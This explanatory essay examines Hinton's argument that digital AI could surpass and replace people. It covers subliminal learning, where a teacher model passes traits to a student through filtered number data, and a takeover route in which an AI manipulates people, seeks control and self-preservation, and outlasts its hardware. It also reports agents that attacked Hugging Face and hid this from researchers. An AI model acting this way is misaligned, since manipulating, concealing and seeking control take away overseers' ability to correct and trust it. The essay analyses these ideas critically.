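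Averaging can also pass on knowledge that no copy could put into words. A cyclist cannot transfer a sense of balance by describing it, but if a network controlling a robot learned to balance, its weight changes would give the skill to every identical robot. Copies still have a very large advantage because they can split up far more material than one person could read, and each gets the combined result without studying the other shares.

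### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Two people who share knowledge can say a lot with one word. Networks that share weights can do something similar with data that look meaningless. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. As Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, describe the main experiment, it went as follows:

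1. The experimenters instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls.
2. The teacher produced sequences of numbers.
3. The experimenters filtered out anything that referred to the trait.
4. They trained a student on the remaining numbers, and it developed a preference for owls.

The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning. It occurred mainly when the teacher and student came from the same base model.

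A small network shows why the starting weights could matter. Its middle unit has activity h, which starts at 1, and its "number" and "owl" outputs both equal h. Training a teacher to prefer owls raises h to 1.2, and both outputs rise with it. If a student with the same connections learns to match only the number output by changing h, its owl output also rises to 1.2, although nobody trained it on owls. In a student whose owl output is −h, the same training would move the owl output from −1 to −1.2, away from the teacher's. Cloud and colleagues proved more generally that, under suitable conditions, imitating any of the teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights in the teacher's direction.

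Blank and colleagues traced the effect to a single direction in the model's internal activity. Instructing the teacher to love an animal shifts its activity along this direction, and training the student on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activity in nearly the same way. Undoing the shift in the trained student removed more than half of the acquired behaviour. By their account, transfer between different models is weak because they represent the same concept by different directions.

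More recent experiments show that a shared start helps but is not necessary. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites transfer between different models when the teacher answers a broad range of questions. Tang and colleagues got it with number sequences alone. They trained many students with 160 million weights on numbers from teachers with a favourite animal, and compared them with control students whose teachers had none:

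| What teacher and student shared before the experiment | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| The same trained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| The order of the training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The gain is the increase, in percentage points, in the probability that the student names the teacher's animal. In a second family of models, sharing the whole trained model again gave the largest gains, but sharing only the random starting weights did no better than sharing nothing. Having the same weights seems to matter most at the end of ordinary training, when the teacher acquires its trait and the student begins to learn from it.

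When students trained on the teacher's full probabilities instead of its chosen numbers, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for students built from the same model as the teacher. The student's targets help explain this, because they included the teacher's probabilities for animal names even though the training texts mentioned no animals. In a version of the test that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, removing those names sharply reduced the transfer.

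For Hinton's argument, this means copies of a digital model have a second way to pass on what they have learned. One copy can change another through its outputs alone, including in ways that a person reading those outputs would miss. People cannot rely on this effect because no two brains start with the same connection strengths.

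## From faster learning to surpassing and replacing people

Hinton's conclusion depends on three inferences: that copies gather more knowledge than any person, that this knowledge makes them more intelligent, and that their greater intelligence leads them to replace people. The case for the first is strong. Results since 2023 support the idea that AI can surpass people, but they do not show that greater knowledge is the reason. The third inference needs further premises about the goals of digital systems, and those premises do not follow from copying or averaging.

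### The doctor with 100 million patients

In the Coconote transcript of his EmTech Digital interview, Hinton compares a doctor who has seen 1,000 patients with one who has seen 100 million. If a disease affects one person in 100,000, the first doctor has about a 1% chance of having seen a case. The second has seen about 1,000 cases, enough to notice which early symptoms go with the disease and which patients recover. A human doctor who saw 30 new patients every working day would need about 13,000 years to see 100 million, but copies of a digital model can divide the patients among themselves.

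The example requires data from many patients in one place, and people can arrange that too. Epidemiologists find patterns in millions of medical records without meeting any of the patients. Having more patients also doesn't establish what causes a pattern. If doctors give a drug mainly to the sickest people, those who take it may die more often even though it helps them, and the misleading pattern will be just as clear in 100 million records.

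Hinton's second claimed advantage is that backpropagation may be a better learning procedure than the brain's. He estimated that GPT-4 knew perhaps a thousand times as much as a person, with about a trillion connections against the brain's 100 trillion, which would be 100,000 times as much knowledge per connection. Analytics India Magazine's *Superintelligence Timeline Now Shrinks to 20 Years* quotes a similar figure from the Romanes Lecture, thousands of times more knowledge in "about 2% of the weights".

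But most of that ratio could come from a shortage of data. At 10 bits a second, a person takes in only about 17 billion bits in a lifetime. That is one bit for every 6,000 of the brain's 100 trillion connections, even if the person forgets nothing. A large network can store about 2 bits per connection, so by this measure even a brain with a perfect learning procedure would look about 12,000 times less efficient than a language model. Counting everything people see would raise the human total enormously, but then a person would also have far more than a thousandth of GPT-4's knowledge.

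A brain has many connections but few experiences, so it has to learn a lot from each one, while a language model has to compress far more text than it can store. People are much better at learning from limited data. Someone who heard nonstop speech for 16 hours a day, at four words a second, would have heard about 1.7 billion words by the age of 20, and real children hear far less than that. The 8-billion-weight model that Morris and colleagues mention trained on 15 trillion tokens, thousands of times as much. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model, because it covers more languages and subjects than any 20-year-old and starts from random weights, while evolution has already shaped a child's brain.

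### How much each copy learns

Ferenc Huszár raised two objections in *Mortal Komputation*, a May 2023 blog post he wrote after Hinton's talks in Cambridge. One is that having many copies helps little if each learns little from an experience. If 10,000 copies each learn a ten-thousandth of what a person would, together they learn about as much as one person.

Huszár's example involves apples and oranges, but any rule that fits into a sentence would illustrate the point. A shop assistant who hears that refunds now need a manager's signature can follow the rule with the next customer. Teaching a network the rule from individual refunds would take many examples, and dividing them among copies would save time without reducing the number needed. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with invented biographies, networks also needed many repetitions of each fact.

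However, a language model doesn't have to learn the rule from examples, because it can apply the rule at once if its input includes the instruction. To make the change last, a company can have the model write thousands of replies that follow the rule and then train it on them. Every copy then follows the rule without the instruction. The owl experiments show that this can work even by accident, since the teacher's preference began as an instruction in words. Huszár's objection still holds where a description is not enough to teach the lesson, as with many physical skills.

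His other objection is that although nobody has found a learning procedure for analog hardware that scales as well as backpropagation, one might still exist. The brain is good evidence for Huszár's point. It has 100 trillion connections, and Hinton himself describes it as analog and thinks it probably doesn't use backpropagation. The Cambridge abstract, as the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk published it, accurately refers only to procedures "yet found". But its conclusion is about biological computation in general, and supporting that would require a comparison with the brain's own learning procedure, which nobody knows.

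### From knowledge to intelligence

In May 2023, Hinton said that reasoning was "the area where we're still better". He put GPT-4's reasoning at an IQ of about 80 or 90, though its answer to one puzzle had impressed him. In the puzzle, a house has white, blue and yellow rooms, yellow paint fades to white within a year, and the owner wants all the rooms to be white in two years' time. GPT-4's answer was to paint the blue rooms yellow.

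When Hinton first made his argument, he believed that the best model knew about a thousand times as much as a person but reasoned worse than the average person. This counts against his inference from knowledge to intelligence as he stated it, because knowing far more than people had not yet made the model better at reasoning than they were.

His more recent account relies on a different mechanism. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings*, reports a talk in New York in which Hinton pointed to AlphaGo, which first imitated human experts, then far surpassed them once it began generating its own training data. Hinton thinks language models can do something similar by reasoning from what they already believe. For example, a model might believe Anna is older than Ben, Ben is older than Carl, and Carl is older than Anna. The first two beliefs imply that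 Anna is older than Carl, so at least one of the three is wrong, and training can push the model towards a consistent set of beliefs.

A language model can learn without new data by resolving inconsistencies among its own beliefs, and Hinton expects this to make language models "hugely smarter". An inconsistency doesn't show which belief is wrong, though, so a model could become consistent and still be mistaken. Mathematics is the most favourable case because a computer can check a finished proof. Hinton predicted that AI would surpass the world's best mathematicians within a decade.

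Lichtenberg reports that on the morning of the talk, an AI had proved a theorem proposed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, using a branch of mathematics that nobody had thought to apply to it. Hinton considered this a landmark. Knowing many branches of mathematics presumably helped, which gives some support to the inference from knowledge to intelligence. But the system also had to find the connection and work out the proof, which took more than recall. Hinton's remark that people are better at reasoning no longer holds in general.

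The Erdős proof doesn't show how much weight sharing contributed. A single machine trained on the same batches would reach essentially the same weights, but much later. The speed matters because a model that improves by attempting millions of problems can divide them among many copies and pool the gradients. But Hinton already attributed GPT-4's breadth to copies sharing what they learned, and he rated its reasoning below people's, so weight sharing alone can't explain the progress since then.

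### What replacement would require

Hinton's EmTech Digital interview contains most of his route from a more intelligent system to the replacement of people:

1. Someone gives the system the ability to set subgoals, which are intermediate aims on the way to a larger goal.
2. The system works out that more control would help it achieve its other goals.
3. It manipulates people to get that control. Models can learn how from novels and from Machiavelli, and a much smarter system could steer adults as easily as a parent who asks a two-year-old to choose between peas and cauliflower.
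4. It outlasts any particular machine, because its stored weights can run on other hardware.
5. It keeps people around for a while to run the power stations, and after that "maybe not". Humanity would then have been "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence".

By August 2025, Hinton had added staying alive to the subgoals he thought AI may develop. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying there is good reason to expect it of "any kind of agentic AI", meaning AI that acts on its own to achieve goals.

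Weight sharing could make a system better at manipulation by giving it more knowledge, and copying could help it survive, but neither gives it a reason to want control. Stored weights also help people, who can use them to test a system in isolation or go back to an earlier version.

When the interviewer raised this problem, Hinton called it "a very good point". People avoid injury and seek food because evolution built those goals into them, but digital systems did not evolve. He answered that the goals people give them may be enough to make them seek control, since control is useful for so many purposes. For this to end in a takeover, the system must keep pursuing its goals over a long period instead of finishing a task and stopping. It must also give those goals priority over leaving people in charge, and expect an attempt to take control to succeed.

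Greater intelligence might remove one of the dangers. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports Hinton's example of an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might decide to get rid of people, while a really smart one would realise that the people who set the task wanted a better world to live in. But a system can understand what people want without caring about it, and Hinton said the main concern of present systems is "to achieve whatever goal you give them". He added that even a very benevolent superintelligence would often take control to get things done, in which case people would lose control without necessarily dying out.

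By then Hinton could cite a real incident: in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By his account, they had been told to work out how to exploit a software flaw, and they also learned to collaborate and conspired to hide what they had done from researchers. This is fairly good evidence that systems can adopt harmful subgoals nobody gave them, but weaker evidence of a general drive for control, because the agents' assigned task was already to break into something. Hinton said such agents had learned to talk to each other, which is different from averaging weights.

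Digital minds' lack of an evolutionary past is also one reason Hinton hopes they will be less prone to religion and war, a hope he repeated in the Romanes Lecture. Presumably they would have less use for an afterlife because they need not die, and less reason to fight for a tribe because they never lived in one. But Gardels reports that in the same lecture Hinton expected superintelligences to compete for resources, with the more aggressive ones winning. That competition would be a kind of evolution, and it could produce the traits that digital minds are supposed to lack.

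At the New York talk, Hinton applied this idea to AI companies. He traced human hostility towards outsiders to competition between warring bands of chimps, and he expects the race to build the smartest AI to produce "things that aren't nice beings towards us". The analogy is loose because companies choose which systems to keep, and customers have reasons to prefer systems that treat them well. It would fit better if AI systems competed for computers and energy and people weren't choosing among them.

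The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to the talk on other grounds. Lichtenberg quotes his view that language models are "interactive fiction", trained to predict the language of beings, and suggests that much of the urgency disappears if Marcus is right. That doesn't follow, because a system with no experiences could still take control if it planned well and acted on its plans.

### Forecasts, maternal instincts and Huang's criticism

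In the Romanes Lecture, Hinton gave "a probability of 0.5" that AI will get smarter than people within 20 years and said that it will probably be much smarter within a hundred, according to Analytics India Magazine. In June 2024 he told BNN Bloomberg (2024) that the chance for the next 20 years was 50-50.

His forecast for extinction is lower. In the week of the lecture, he told a *Financial Times* columnist that a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years would be a reasonable number, according to the copy of the column on Today in the Markets. If only a system smarter than people could do this, his two figures imply that the arrival of such a system in that period would carry a one-in-five chance of extinction, so people would probably survive it. Lichtenberg reports that by June 2026 Hinton's estimate was 10% to 20% within 30 years.

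Accounts of the lecture differ on how firmly Hinton answered the question in its title. The columnist says he concluded that digital intelligence will "almost certainly" replace biological intelligence, while Lofthouse (2024), in *WE MIGHT BE DOOMED, BUT IT’S NOT A NEW IDEA*, writes only that it may. Part of the trouble is that "replace" can mean either that AI becomes the leading form of intelligence or that people disappear. Hinton's extinction estimate concerns only the second meaning.

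Since August 2025, his main proposal for avoiding this has been to give AI "maternal instincts". According to a later Fortune article, the only example he can cite of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one is a mother and her baby. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he said, according to ABC 17 News. He expects most caring superintelligences to keep the instinct because they wouldn't want people to die. The logic of subgoals would then work in people's favor, since a system that cares about people has a reason to protect that goal from change.

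Hinton admits that he doesn't know how to build a maternal instinct into AI, and the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li told CNN that she respectfully disagreed with his approach. Mothers' instincts evolved, so developers would have to create them in AI some other way. They would also need a way to tell a system that cares about people from one that only acts as if it does.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, attacked Hinton's forecasts on a *New York Times* podcast in September 2026. *'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him saying that "all of his predictions have been wrong" and that the extinction estimate is "not grounded on science". In a *Guardian* interview published on 13 October, Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. He said nobody would get on a bus after hearing that it had a 10% chance of crashing.

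Huang is right that the estimate is a personal judgement, because there are no past takeovers to count as an insurer counts bus crashes. The bus comparison shows why a 10% risk would be worth acting on, but it gives no reason to think the risk is 10%. But Huang's "all" is too strong. Hinton did abandon his prediction that future computers would be mortal and modelled on the brain within months of making it. His 20-year forecast runs until 2044 and his forecast about mathematicians until 2036, so neither has failed yet. The two men also agree on the need for precautions. Huang said in the same podcast that AI labs that lack control should not ship their products, and Hinton signed an open letter calling for international standards for containing models that can hack.

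Hinton's warnings continued into November. TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off never developing* reports his view that a serious incident may have to happen before governments regulate AI properly. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, reports a similar warning from an interview published on 20 November. Hinton then answered Huang again, according to the Chinese news site Sina's *AI教父辛顿公开反驳黄仁勋* (2026), saying that researchers who believe AI may threaten human survival would be irresponsible to keep silent about it.
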